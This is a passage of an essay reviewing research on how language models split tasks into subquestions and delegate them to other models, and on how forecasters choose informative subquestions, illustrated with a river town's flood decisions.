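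Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, separated the roles more strictly. Their lead model cannot search the web or open a file. It can only delegate a subtask or give the final answer. For each subtask it writes an instruction, selects background information, and chooses the tools and the model that will do the work. They tested the system on GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps of research, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the solver:

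| Lead model | Correct answers | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | $0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters | 57.0% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 68.5% | $0.68 |

The small leader was trained to imitate about 2,000 records of Gemini leading other tasks. This recovered half of what the system had lost by changing leaders. Part of the improvement came from the trained model making 56 per cent more attempts. Even the untrained small leader helped somewhat, since Gemini working alone in a simple loop of reasoning and acting scored only 49.1 per cent.

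Ruan and colleagues also kept Gemini as the leader and changed the solver. Accuracy then ranged from 60.6 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 80.0 per cent with Gemini. A weaker solver could therefore lower accuracy almost as much as a weaker leader. However, this comparison understates the effect of a weak solver, because none of the solvers was as small as Qwen3-8B.

Another of their experiments tested whether subquestions should be self-contained. On 50 GAIA questions, the system got 48 right when the leader selected what each solver needed to know, compared with 43 when solvers received only an instruction and 42 when they received everything the leader knew. The sample is small, but the pattern fits Ought's relay, in which players used up their ten minutes reading long notes. The decomposer therefore needs a sense of relevance to decide what each solver should know, as well as what to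 ask.

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic comparison of leaders. It tested ten models as leaders on eight kinds of task, all with the same pool of solvers. The leaders could not use tools or answer the questions themselves, and the researchers hid part of the material from them so that they could not succeed just by knowing the answer. Average scores still ranged from 25.2 for Qwen3-30b-a3b to 50.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the choice of leader can double a system's score even when the available solvers stay the same.

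Gao and colleagues then had a language model grade how well each leader split the task, delegated the parts and combined the results. Leaders scored lowest overall on combining, and weak leaders did especially badly at it. So some of the apparent difference in leaders' skill at choosing subquestions is probably a difference in their skill at combining the answers.

### Small models in charge of large ones

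Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) found in *ToolOrchestra* that the most capable model did not lead best, contrary to what one would expect if a good leader needs general understanding. They gave several models the same tools, including web search, a program for running code, and other language models, and tested them on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields.

| Leader | Tools available | Score |
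|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Search and code only | 35.1% |
| GPT-5 | Also other language models | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Search and code only | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Also other language models | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | Also other language models | 37.1% |

As leader, the untrained small model, Qwen3-8B, beat GPT-5 by more than 9 points, mainly because it usually passed its work to GPT-5. GPT-5 passed most of its own work to GPT-5-mini, a weaker model. How well either model split the questions had little to do with the result. Even a very weak leader can do well if it hands the question to the best available solver.

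Su and colleagues trained the small model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, low cost and speed. This raised its score by 6.5 points and cut its cost to about a third (averaged over this test and another). The trained model still led best when they replaced the language models in its toolbox with others it had never used. The results suggest that a leading model needs to know its solvers, since GPT-5 had much more general knowledge than Qwen3-8B but chose its helpers badly.

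This system also takes some of the user's values as input. A user can ask for private local search instead of web search, or accept a higher cost for a better answer, and the training rewarded the model for following such preferences. In a test of this ability, the trained leader scored 46.7 on the exam questions and GPT-5 scored 34.6. A model that splits tasks can therefore work from someone else's stated priorities, but these priorities concern how to find an answer and are much easier to specify than what a town owes its neighbours.

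*SciOrch* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses an 8-billion-parameter model to split up science questions that involve charts and other images, and the model can send each part to any of 16 commercial models. This approach makes sense because the commercial models have different strengths. For example, one may be better at reading a graph while another is better at explaining the mechanism behind it.

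On 240 test questions, the small model got 27.5 per cent right by itself. As an untrained leader it reached 40.0 per cent, well below the 52.9 per cent that Gemini 3 Pro achieved alone, so a system with good solvers can still do badly if its leader is poor. After training, the system reached 56.7 per cent in the main run and averaged 55.2 per cent over five runs. That average is only about five questions better than Gemini's score.

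When Guo and colleagues trained the small model to answer the questions directly, its score rose by less than 4 points. Training it to lead raised the system's score by more than 15 points, using only 176 training questions. This supports the idea that a small model can learn to split and delegate tasks more easily than it can learn the science. It also qualifies the claim that the skill is hard to acquire, because the model learned from its own successes and failures instead of copying a better leader, although it had strong solvers to practise with and questions with known answers.

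Producing usable subquestions also seems to require a minimum level of ability, since a version with 4 billion parameters could not do it in early trials. The training and test questions came from the same two collections, so the results do not show whether the small leader would perform well on unfamiliar kinds of question.

### When carrying out the step is the problem

Park and Kwon (2026) argue in *Multi²* that researchers have paid too much attention to splitting tasks and too little to carrying out the parts. They studied text-based simulations where a model must complete tasks such as finding a plant. In their system, one component sets subgoals and another carries them out. Both use the same underlying language model, each with its own small set of added parameters.

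In these simulations, a sensible subgoal is often not enough, because the component that acts may issue commands that the simulation rejects or repeat an action that achieves nothing. Each small error also changes the situation for the next decision, until the system has drifted from its original aim.

The researchers trained each component either to copy good examples or by reinforcement learning. The system did best when the subgoal-setter learned by copying and the executor by reinforcement learning, and worst when the methods were swapped. When both learned by copying, the typical result was competitive, but the system failed often. These results fit the hypothesis that splitting a task is easy to learn by copying, and they suggest that execution is harder to learn that way because no set of examples covers everything that can go wrong.

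With this training, the system usually beat Glider, an earlier system that mainly updates its planner during practice and leaves the executor largely unchanged. On familiar kinds of task in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science, it scored 67.6 against Glider's 60.5 with one underlying model, and 70.0 against 58.3 with another. On unfamiliar kinds, it did slightly worse than Glider with the first model (30.7 against 34.4). Because the two systems differ in several ways, better execution may not account for the whole gain.

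The conclusion seems to conflict with *Planner Matters!*, where training the planner helped more than training the actor. The most likely reason is that the hard part of the work differs between the two settings. An actor told which button to click needs little further skill, whereas the executor in a simulation has to find out which of many possible commands will work.

### Subquestions that suit the solver

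*Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) shows why a weaker model can fail when it copies a better model's subquestions, although such copying has looked workable so far. In the paper's experiments, a user gives examples of inputs and outputs, and the system has to find a program that turns the inputs into the outputs.

In their illustration, the input is the list 9, 1, 4, 0, 1 and the output is 14, 4. This program works:

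1. Subtract 2 from every number, which gives 7, −1, 2, −2, −1.
2. Keep only the positive numbers, which gives 7, 2.
3. Double them, which gives 14, 4.

The decomposer predicts the list that the next step should produce. The solver then looks for a single operation that produces that list. The system runs the operation, and the decomposer predicts the next list.

A decomposer is usually trained to imitate the intermediate lists from a reference program, and it receives credit for coming close. Suppose it predicts 7, 0, 2, 3, −1 as the first list. It receives credit because three of the five numbers are correct. However, the input contains the number 1 twice, and the prediction turns one of them into 0 and the other into −1. No operation in the system's programming language can do that, so the solver cannot produce the predicted list.

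Solver-aware training adds a check on whether the solver can use the prediction:

1. The decomposer generates a candidate list, with some randomness.
2. It also generates the list that it currently rates most likely.
3. The solver, which stays fixed throughout, receives each list in turn and gives a probability for the correct next operation.
4. If the candidate makes the correct operation more probable than the other list does, the decomposer becomes more likely to generate it in future. Otherwise it becomes less likely to.

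The size of the adjustment depends on

advantage = log P(correct operation | candidate) − log P(correct operation | most likely list)

For example, if the solver gives the correct operation a probability of 60 per cent with the candidate list and 20 per cent with the other list, the advantage is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If the candidate list lowers the probability to 5 per cent, the advantage is about −1.4. The decomposer also continues to imitate the reference lists during this training. Without this imitation, the system solved fewer than 20 per cent of the test tasks.

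Zenkner and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on Deepcoder, a standard set of list-processing tasks:

| | Imitation only | Imitation and solver feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted list matches the reference | 79.2% | 31.7% |
| Solver finds the correct next operation | 73.0% | 87.2% |
| System solves the whole task | 66.5% | 73.6% |

The decomposer with solver feedback matched the reference much less often, but its subgoals were more useful to the solver. It also did better on a second set of list tasks (64.9 per cent against 58.5). On text-editing tasks where the steps can come in only one order, both methods solved 94.1 per cent. These tasks are a good control because feedback about which split suits the solver should not help when only one split is possible.

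With the actual reference splits, the solver solved 94.7 per cent of the Deepcoder tasks, far more than with either decomposer, so the splits themselves were not bad. The trouble came mostly from imperfect copies of them. Solver feedback seems to have taught the decomposer to make errors that the solver could work around.

In some cases, though, the reference split did not suit the solver. Of 2,000 Deepcoder tasks, the solver-aware system solved about 63 that the same solver failed with the reference lists. For one task, the reference program took five steps, each of them possible, but the solver could not follow them. The solver-aware system found a different four-step program.

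The same point applies to the river town. A hydrologist can answer "What will the wall do to the village downstream?", but a program that only calculates water levels needs a question such as how much the wall will raise the river at the village bridge in a given flood. The council would then need someone else to turn the water level into an estimate of damage. Both ways of splitting the problem are logically sound, but only the second is useful to a council that has the program and no hydrologist.

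### Why the results differ

The type of task explains much of the disagreement. In school maths, the wording of a problem nearly determines the subquestions. *Divide-or-Conquer?* found that writing them all at the start worked slightly better than choosing each one after seeing the previous answer (65.1 against 62.9), and used less than half as much text. A research question or a shopping task is more like the work of Simon's architect, because the leader discovers what to ask next along the way. The same contrast appears within *SwarmBench*, where the lowest-scoring leader, Qwen3-30b-a3b, came third out of ten on difficult maths problems but last or joint last on each of the other seven kinds of task.

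An untrained small leader usually does badly, but training it to imitate a better one recovered nearly all of the lost performance on DROP and half of it on GAIA. The skill can therefore be copied easily for short questions but only partly for long investigations. A leader trained this way may reproduce the usual first steps but still have trouble when an investigation takes an unusual turn.

The size of the gap between the models can also mislead, so a fair comparison of the two roles should put the same weak model in each. *Divide-or-Conquer?* did this and found that the solver mattered more, while *Planner Matters!* used the same range of models in every role and found that the planner mattered more. *AOrchestra* compared a very small leader with much larger solvers, and the two small leaders trained in *ToolOrchestra* and *SciOrch* could call on some of the strongest models of their time.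 Their success shows that a small leader can be good enough, but not that leading is generally easier than solving.

These results count against the strong version of the objection, that choosing the questions is most of the work. Choosing them badly is the main source of failure on some tasks but hardly matters on others. The results better support the narrower claim that the decomposer must account for what its solvers can handle. A general language model can work with a clumsy subquestion. With GPT-4 as the solver, scores on school maths stayed between 88.5 and 91.5 whichever of the three decomposers wrote the subquestions. The much narrower solver in the list-processing experiments failed when a subgoal was slightly wrong. Writing the questions would therefore be harder in a plan that relies on strictly bounded tools than in one that allows general tools.

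### What happens when the question itself is wrong

All these experiments start from a task that somebody else has framed. Most of the tasks also have an answer that a program can check, or at least a clear standard of success. The experiments measure how well models split a task, delegate the parts and combine the results, but they provide very little evidence about framing. For example, whoever wrote a maths problem about a copy editor's weekly earnings has already decided whose income counts, over what period and in what currency.

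The training methods depend on problems with known answers. *ToolOrchestra* rewards its lead model only if the final answer is correct. If the council's question about the flood wall were one of its training problems, the expected answer would be "build" or "do nothing". A model that proposed moving the houses uphill would get no reward, and training would make it less likely to suggest that again. The same method that teaches a model to split questions well could therefore also teach it to accept questions as they are framed.

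Two of the tasks in *SwarmBench* are more open-ended, with no single correct answer. In one, the leader has to organise a review of a research paper by creating reviewers who focus on different aspects, such as novelty or completeness. In the other, it has to produce a long survey article from several papers. The researchers used language models to grade the results, after comparing such grades with human ones.

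Scores varied widely with the choice of leader, from 50.7 to 81.4 for the reviews and from 26.9 to 58.7 for the surveys. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on both, while GPT-5.4 did best on the other six kinds of task. The weakest leader's reviews scored lower than those from all six models that worked alone, so dividing an open-ended task badly can be worse than not dividing it.

These tasks come closer to strategic and moral reasoning because the leader has some freedom to choose which considerations to address. But the benchmark still requires a review and suggests what it should cover. Scores also depend on which considerations the graders recognise as important. If the leader and the graders were trained on similar text, they may overlook the same things, and a review that omits an important objection could still score highly.

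A test of framing would have to include badly posed questions. Researchers could give a model the council's original choice between building a wall and doing nothing, and record whether its answer includes the village or the houses that could move. They could then see whether training on ordinary questions makes such answers more or less common. For moral questions, they would also need graders who disagree, since a single answer key would build one side's values into the score.

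## Forecasting: from a broad strategic question to answerable ones

In many of the language-model experiments, a good solver could make up for a poor subquestion, so the final score didn't show how good the subquestion was. Forecasters can measure a subquestion's quality separately by estimating, before anyone knows the answer, how much that answer would change someone's view of the main question. This only works if both questions will have a definite answer by a definite date, and strategic questions rarely meet that condition when first asked.

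### From scenarios to questions with dates

A forecast that tension between the United States and China will "shape the world" is too vague to score. In 2020 a project called Foretell, run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, tried to turn broad strategic questions into ones a crowd could answer. CSET's analysts described three scenarios for how technology and security might develop over the next five years, with different levels of US–China tension and different fortunes for the AI industry. They broke each scenario into near-term predictors and chose at least one metric for each. The crowd forecast the metrics, and the analysts compared the results with projections from past data to see where the crowd expected a break in the trend.

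Their early results favoured two outcomes in which both tension and Pentagon spending on AI research rise. They expected forecasts of other metrics, such as commercial spending on AI research, to help tell the two apart.

Foretell later moved to the University of Maryland under the name INFER, and then to RAND, which has since closed it. According to RAND's archive, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions, about 490 per question. Measured by the number of contributions, answering questions took far more work than asking them, though each question affected how hundreds of people spent their time.

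The RAND programme also worked with Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, on a fuller method called integrated strategic forecasting, which they published in 2026. Project managers, subject experts, forecasters and the stakeholders who will use the results share the work. It has five steps:

1. The team settles the topic, the objectives, the timetable and who the stakeholders are.
2. It writes scenarios, breaks them into drivers and observable signals, and turns the signals into questions that will have definite answers. It keeps the questions with the highest value of information.
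3. It arranges the questions in a map that links each one to its signal and driver, and decides which matter most.
4. It feeds the forecasters' probabilities and reasons back into the scenarios. If an answer is surprising or contradicts a key assumption, the team reconsiders how it split the problem.
5. It briefs policymakers in time for their planning cycle, then starts again.

Step 1 is framing, and steps 2 and 3 are splitting. The forecasters' task, giving probabilities for precise questions, is best suited to a bounded tool. Returning to the decomposition in step 4 fits Rittel and Webber's view that planners have to keep revising the problem as they learn more. Metaculus has already used AI to draw up a question map, so in practice people do not reserve the splitting for themselves.

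### How much a question is worth

Suppose the river town's council thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its town hall will flood in the next ten years. It could investigate whether a logging company will clear the forest upstream, which has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If the company clears the forest, the council will raise its estimate to 30 per cent, and if not, it will lower it to 5 per cent. The estimate has a 20 per cent chance of changing by 20 percentage points and an 80 per cent chance of changing by 5, so the expected size of the change is 8 percentage points.

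The council could instead investigate whether inspectors will find a serious crack in a dam. Finding one would raise its estimate to 50 per cent, but the probability of that is only 0.01. Finding none would lower the estimate to 9.6 per cent. On average, the answer would change the estimate by about 0.8 percentage points. A crack would be more alarming than logging, but the question about it is worth only a tenth as much because the answer will almost certainly be no.

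The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, uses a measure of information instead of percentage points. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used it to rank questions about the dangers of AI. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives computer code that follows the Institute's. If U is the main event and c stands for either answer to the subquestion, the code computes

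value = Σ P(c) × [P(U|c) log (P(U|c) ÷ P(U)) + (1 − P(U|c)) log ((1 − P(U|c)) ÷ (1 − P(U)))]

The part in square brackets measures how far an answer moves the estimate, and the sum weights each answer by its probability. If the probabilities are consistent, the result is the same expected information gain that Bengio's Scientist AI would use to choose experiments. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit:

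| Event | Probability | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if not | Expected change | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company clears the forest | 20% | 30% | 5% | 8 points | 0.064 bits |
| Inspectors find a crack | 1% | 50% | 9.6% | 0.8 points | 0.0075 bits |
| The owner removes the dam | 5% | 90% | 5.8% | 8 points | 0.142 bits |

The two measures give different results for the third event. Its expected change is the same as for the forest, but it is worth more than twice as many bits, because learning that the dam will fail almost settles whether the town hall will flood. McCaslin and colleagues convert the result into a percentage of the maximum, which is 0.469 bits for an event with a 10 per cent chance, so the question about the forest would score about 14 per cent.

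The best subquestion by this measure would be the main question itself, so *The promise of conditional forecasting* excludes subquestions whose criteria overlap with it. The formula can also reward a subquestion whose answer makes no difference to the forecast. Suppose someone first says 10 per cent and then, after thinking about the logging company, says 13 per cent whether or not it clears the forest. The formula gives this subquestion 0.007 bits, nearly as much as the one about the crack. The essay defends this on the grounds that thinking about the event did change the person's mind. That may be so, but it means a subquestion can score as informative just because the first estimate was careless.

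### Asking experts what would change their minds

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that probability substantially and were at least 10 per cent likely. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event happened and if it didn't.

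To see whether the interviews had helped, the researchers compared 13 of their questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every popular question. The top three from each group were:

| Question | Origin | Average value, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
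| Will AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes or free movement? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| How much revenue will deep learning earn? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Will "superalignment", the alignment of AI far smarter than people, succeed? | Platforms | 0.28% |
| Who will win a well-known bet about the Turing test? | Platforms | 0.27% |
| Will brain emulation be possible? | Platforms | 0.23% |

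Among questions that would have an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For questions about 2050 to 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The popular questions were a weak comparison because nobody had selected them for what they reveal about extinction. People on forecasting platforms usually choose questions because the answers interest them. The result therefore shows that looking for informative questions helps, but not that the search needs experts, since the researchers gave no comparable instructions to novices or to a language model. Even the best question offered only about 6 per cent of the possible information, so the superforecasters expected to remain almost as uncertain after learning its answer.

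The scores also depend on quick guesses by eight people about unlikely and distant events. These scores measure how much people *expect* to change their minds, and McCaslin and colleagues propose checking, starting in 2030, whether forecasters really do.

Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities and whether developers had managed to align AI. The researchers regard this as weak evidence because the groups were small. The experts were also much more worried about AI than the superforecasters, so the groups could have favored different questions because of their opinions rather than their training.

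A question's value therefore depends on whose beliefs it would change. *The promise of conditional forecasting* suggests that people divide up the world differently. Someone who thinks in terms of "institutional competence" may expect a government to handle two crises equally well, so a question about the second adds little. Someone who sees the crises as unrelated may find both questions essential. So whoever chooses the raters can affect which questions are kept, much as Oregon's officials affected their ranking by asking the general public to rate disabilities.

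Small changes in an event can even reverse its effect on a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute published a figure in which experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems took away many people's assets or rights by 2030. A reader objected that such a shock might reduce the danger by making governments act. The researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that in another study a similar group would have become less worried after escalating incidents in which AI killed many people or did great damage. A planner who asked only "Will there be a warning?" would have combined events that moved the estimate in opposite directions.

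The researchers fixed the main question from the start. They defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, so a future in which AI permanently ruled over billions of people would count as a "no". Ranking the subquestions could not correct this definition, because each subquestion was valued by its effect on that outcome.

### Questions written by AI

The interviews took a lot of labour, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could do some of it. At a 2023 workshop described in *The promise of conditional forecasting*, participants judged subquestions without knowing who had written them. On average, they found those from a specially trained GPT-3.5 more informative than those from other participants. The comparison was very small, but GPT-3.5 was already a modest model by then, so the result should mildly surprise anyone who thinks this work takes exceptional understanding.

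FutureSearch, a company that makes AI forecasting systems, has automated question writing on a much larger scale. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. AI agents searched the web and proposed up to seven rough questions for each text. Other agents made the questions precise, and further agents checked whether the questions were clear, worthwhile and possible to settle. The process kept 1,499 of 14,073 questions.

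These were mostly clear. The researchers estimate that about 4 per cent had no valid answer, compared with about 8 per cent of the questions people write for Metaculus. Expert forecasters rated 149 of the agents' questions, accepted about three quarters, and rejected 8 per cent as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Most of the rest were answerable but trivial or uninteresting. The agents asked especially often whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, and the answer was almost always no.

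Bosse and colleagues also tested whether splitting a question into subquestions improves the final forecast. They measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25. For 500 of the questions, an agent wrote three to five subquestions each. GPT-5 researched and forecast each subquestion, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results in its forecast for the main question.

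Splitting questions into subquestions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro as the final forecaster, with the same research, improved it from 0.149 to 0.134 on the full set of questions. Splitting helped a little over half as much as switching to the better forecaster. The gain from splitting is not certain, because the method with subquestions scored better in only 94.4 per cent of the random resamples the researchers drew from their data.

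It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the subquestions. The method added several rounds of research to each forecast, and GPT-5 did most of that research two days after the original research, so it may have found newer information. A fairer test would compare the method with the same amount of research, done on the same day, on either the main question or subquestions drawn at random from the topic. If those did equally well, the benefit would come from doing more research rather than from choosing what to research.

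### Asking a model for its cruxes in advance

A council that consults an AI forecaster might first ask it what its forecast will depend on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether models' answers to this question match what their forecasts actually depend on. They had models forecast the same event many times. In forecasts of a basketball game, for example, whether a team often loses the ball counted as a crux if the forecasts made different assumptions about it and the difference could have changed the predicted winner.

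Their main test used 59 games from March Madness, the American college basketball tournament, and GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. It worked like this:

1. The model wrote nine forecasts of each game from a fixed set of reports on the two teams.
2. The same model compared every pair of forecasts and listed the factual questions on which they disagreed.
3. Separately, it read all the reports, without seeing the forecasts, and listed the questions on which it expected reasonable analysts to disagree.
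4. The researchers took 25 questions from each list and used another program to group those that meant the same thing.
5. They counted the groups that contained questions from both lists.

They then shuffled the labels showing which list each question came from and counted again. If the lists were two samples of the same questions, shuffling would make little difference. A group of four questions, for instance, would contain both labels about 89 per cent of the time. But only 13.4 per cent of the groups contained questions from both lists, compared with 39.2 per cent after shuffling.

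The model therefore did worse than a random shuffle, which means that the cruxes it predicted were systematically different from the real ones. For the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, it predicted that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts disagreed about details such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The result doesn't mean that the model's predictions were worse than random questions about basketball.

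Some of the difference was in how specific the questions were. When the researchers asked for more specific predictions, the gap shrank by about a third, from 24.7 points to 16.4. The overlap didn't grow, and the gap shrank only because the shuffled figure fell.

The result was similar for 15 events from Metaculus, where 39.9 per cent of the groups contained both kinds of question, compared with 70.9 per cent after shuffling. For these events, GPT-5 nano wrote the forecasts, GPT-5.4 predicted the cruxes, and GPT-5.4 mini extracted the real ones. GPT-5.4 was given only the wording of each question, while the forecaster could search the web, so GPT-5.4 had little chance of predicting a disagreement about something found in the search. That limitation doesn't apply to the basketball games, where three open models, from the Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS families, also fell short.

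Reber and colleagues counted every crux equally, so the missed ones may have been trivial. A disagreement about one team's turnovers in a past game might barely affect the forecast, and the free throws might matter more to someone who wants to understand the game. Weighting each crux by its value of information would show whether the missed ones were important, but they haven't done this yet. Most of the models were also small.

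If the result holds up, a council shouldn't rely on asking a tool in advance what its advice will depend on. It could get a better list of those factors by requesting the advice many times and comparing the answers. That procedure is mechanical, but it finds only points on which the forecasts differ, so it would miss the village downstream if every forecast left it out.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) did use value of information, and measured it from changes in real bettors' opinions. The researchers took 293 questions from Polymarket, where people bet on events and the price of a bet indicates how likely bettors think the event is. For each question, eight models each received up to ten news articles and wrote one subquestion that should have an answer within a period of up to 30 days. Another model determined when the answer became known. The researchers then compared the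 average market price in the 24 hours before that moment with the average in the 24 hours after.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored best, with 0.016 bits, which corresponds to a shift of about 7 points in a market that starts at 50 per cent. Picking a random moment in the period scored 0.007 (about 5 points), because prices are always moving a little, and picking the best moment in hindsight scored 0.129 (about 21 points). Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also did significantly better than random timing, but the five weaker models did not.

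Models can't realistically be expected to reach the hindsight score, since many large price movements come from events nobody could have foreseen. But they often lost points by wording their questions poorly. In October 2025 thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, and bettors estimated the chance that any would be returned by the end of the year. Five models asked whether police would announce an arrest or, in some versions, either an arrest or a charge. When police arrested two suspects, the market's estimate rose from about 24 to 43 per cent, and these models scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether a suspect would be arrested *and* charged. It scored 0.002 bits because the charges came four days later, after the market had reacted.

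That difference reflects timing more than understanding. In another example, bettors bet on whether the South Korean pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025. Llama-3.3-70B's subquestion was only whether the members would make a public statement about their plans. Even a statement that they would never return would have counted as a "yes", but the subquestion scored 0.502 because it resolved when the group announced its return. Gemini's subquestion, whether there would be an official announcement of new group activities, was more sensible but scored 0.0007. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute a price change to the subquestion alone, and they treat only the averages as meaningful.

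The averages support the premise that choosing questions takes general understanding. Scores had a 0.90 correlation with an index of general capability, and models that forecast better also tended to write better subquestions. But eight models are a small sample, and their scores ranged only from 0.009 to 0.016. In a further test, other models received Claude Opus 4.6's subquestions along with the eventual answers. Their Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176, so the subquestions were informative, although a real forecaster would not have the answers in advance.

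### How well AI answers forecasting questions

These modest scores contrast with how well AI now answers questions that people give it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too small a lead to show a real difference (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

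Individual professionals still have an edge, since four of the ten beat every AI system. A team of all 274 systems did much worse than the best ten and trailed the professionals by about 12 points. Adding more forecasters therefore doesn't help if most of them are weaker.

The questions in these contests come with their dates and criteria already set. Typical examples, according to Metaculus, are how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by 15 March. Near-parity on such questions shows that AI can do the solver's job very well in forecasting, but not whether the questions should matter to a strategist.

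In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on a different test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that this comparison used human forecasts from 2024, made by people working largely alone, and that many of the questions could be settled from a sports or climate database. It also says the Metaculus professionals have won all their contests "by a large margin". That fairly describes most contests up to mid-2025, but not the team results in 2026.

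Good Judgment's better objection is about how questions are chosen. Good Judgment gets its topics from people who have decisions to make, and argues that forecasting otherwise risks becoming a parlour game. Accuracy on questions that somebody else chose does not answer this objection.

### Clear questions, informative questions and decisions

Good Judgment has also argued that AI writes poor questions. Adler (2025), in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, describes what happened when the company asked four leading AI systems for forecasting questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. The faults he found were of different kinds:

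- Gemini assumed that exact casualty figures were available, and Claude asked about a 50 per cent change in sanctions without saying how to measure them. These questions were unclear.
- ChatGPT favoured action by the United Nations, where Russia can veto anything the Security Council proposes. Such a question can be perfectly clear, but the answer is so predictable that it tells people little.
- Grok wrote questions that would have answers only long after the fighting had ended. These might be clear and informative, but they would come too late for a policymaker.

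Most of Adler's complaints concern clarity, which is also what FutureSearch's agents check most thoroughly. FutureSearch's figures suggest that careful checking largely solves that problem. Good Judgment and FutureSearch both sell forecasting services, and each has a reason to favor its own conclusion, since Adler writes forecasting questions for a living and FutureSearch benefits if AI can do that work. Adler expected AI to improve, and by 2026 Good Judgment was using it to help generate questions, though people were still involved in all its client work.

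A question can be clear and informative and still make no difference to a decision. Suppose the river town could move its town hall uphill for 4 million, which would prevent 10 million of damage if the old site flooded. Moving is worthwhile only if the chance of a flood is above 40 per cent (4 ÷ 10). News about the forest would change the council's estimate to 30 or 5 per cent, and in either case the town hall would stay where it is. The question about the crack is much less informative, but it is a crux because finding a crack would raise the estimate to 50 per cent.

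The value of an answer to the council is the probability of getting news that changes its decision, multiplied by what the better decision saves. If inspectors find a crack, moving saves an expected 5 million and costs 4 million. The chance of this is 1 per cent, so the answer is worth 10,000. The last column below shows what happens if the council also counts another 10 million of losses to nearby villages, which keep their records in the building:

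| Event | Value of information | Worth to the council, town's losses only | Worth to the council, villages included |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company clears the forest | 0.064 bits | 0 | 400,000 |
| Inspectors find a crack | 0.0075 bits | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| The owner removes the dam | 0.142 bits | 250,000 | 700,000 |

Counting the villages halves the threshold to 20 per cent. The question about the forest goes from worthless to nearly seven times as valuable as the one about the crack, though no probability has changed. A forecasting tool could supply every probability in this example and a short program could do the rest of the arithmetic, but the council would still have to decide which column to use.
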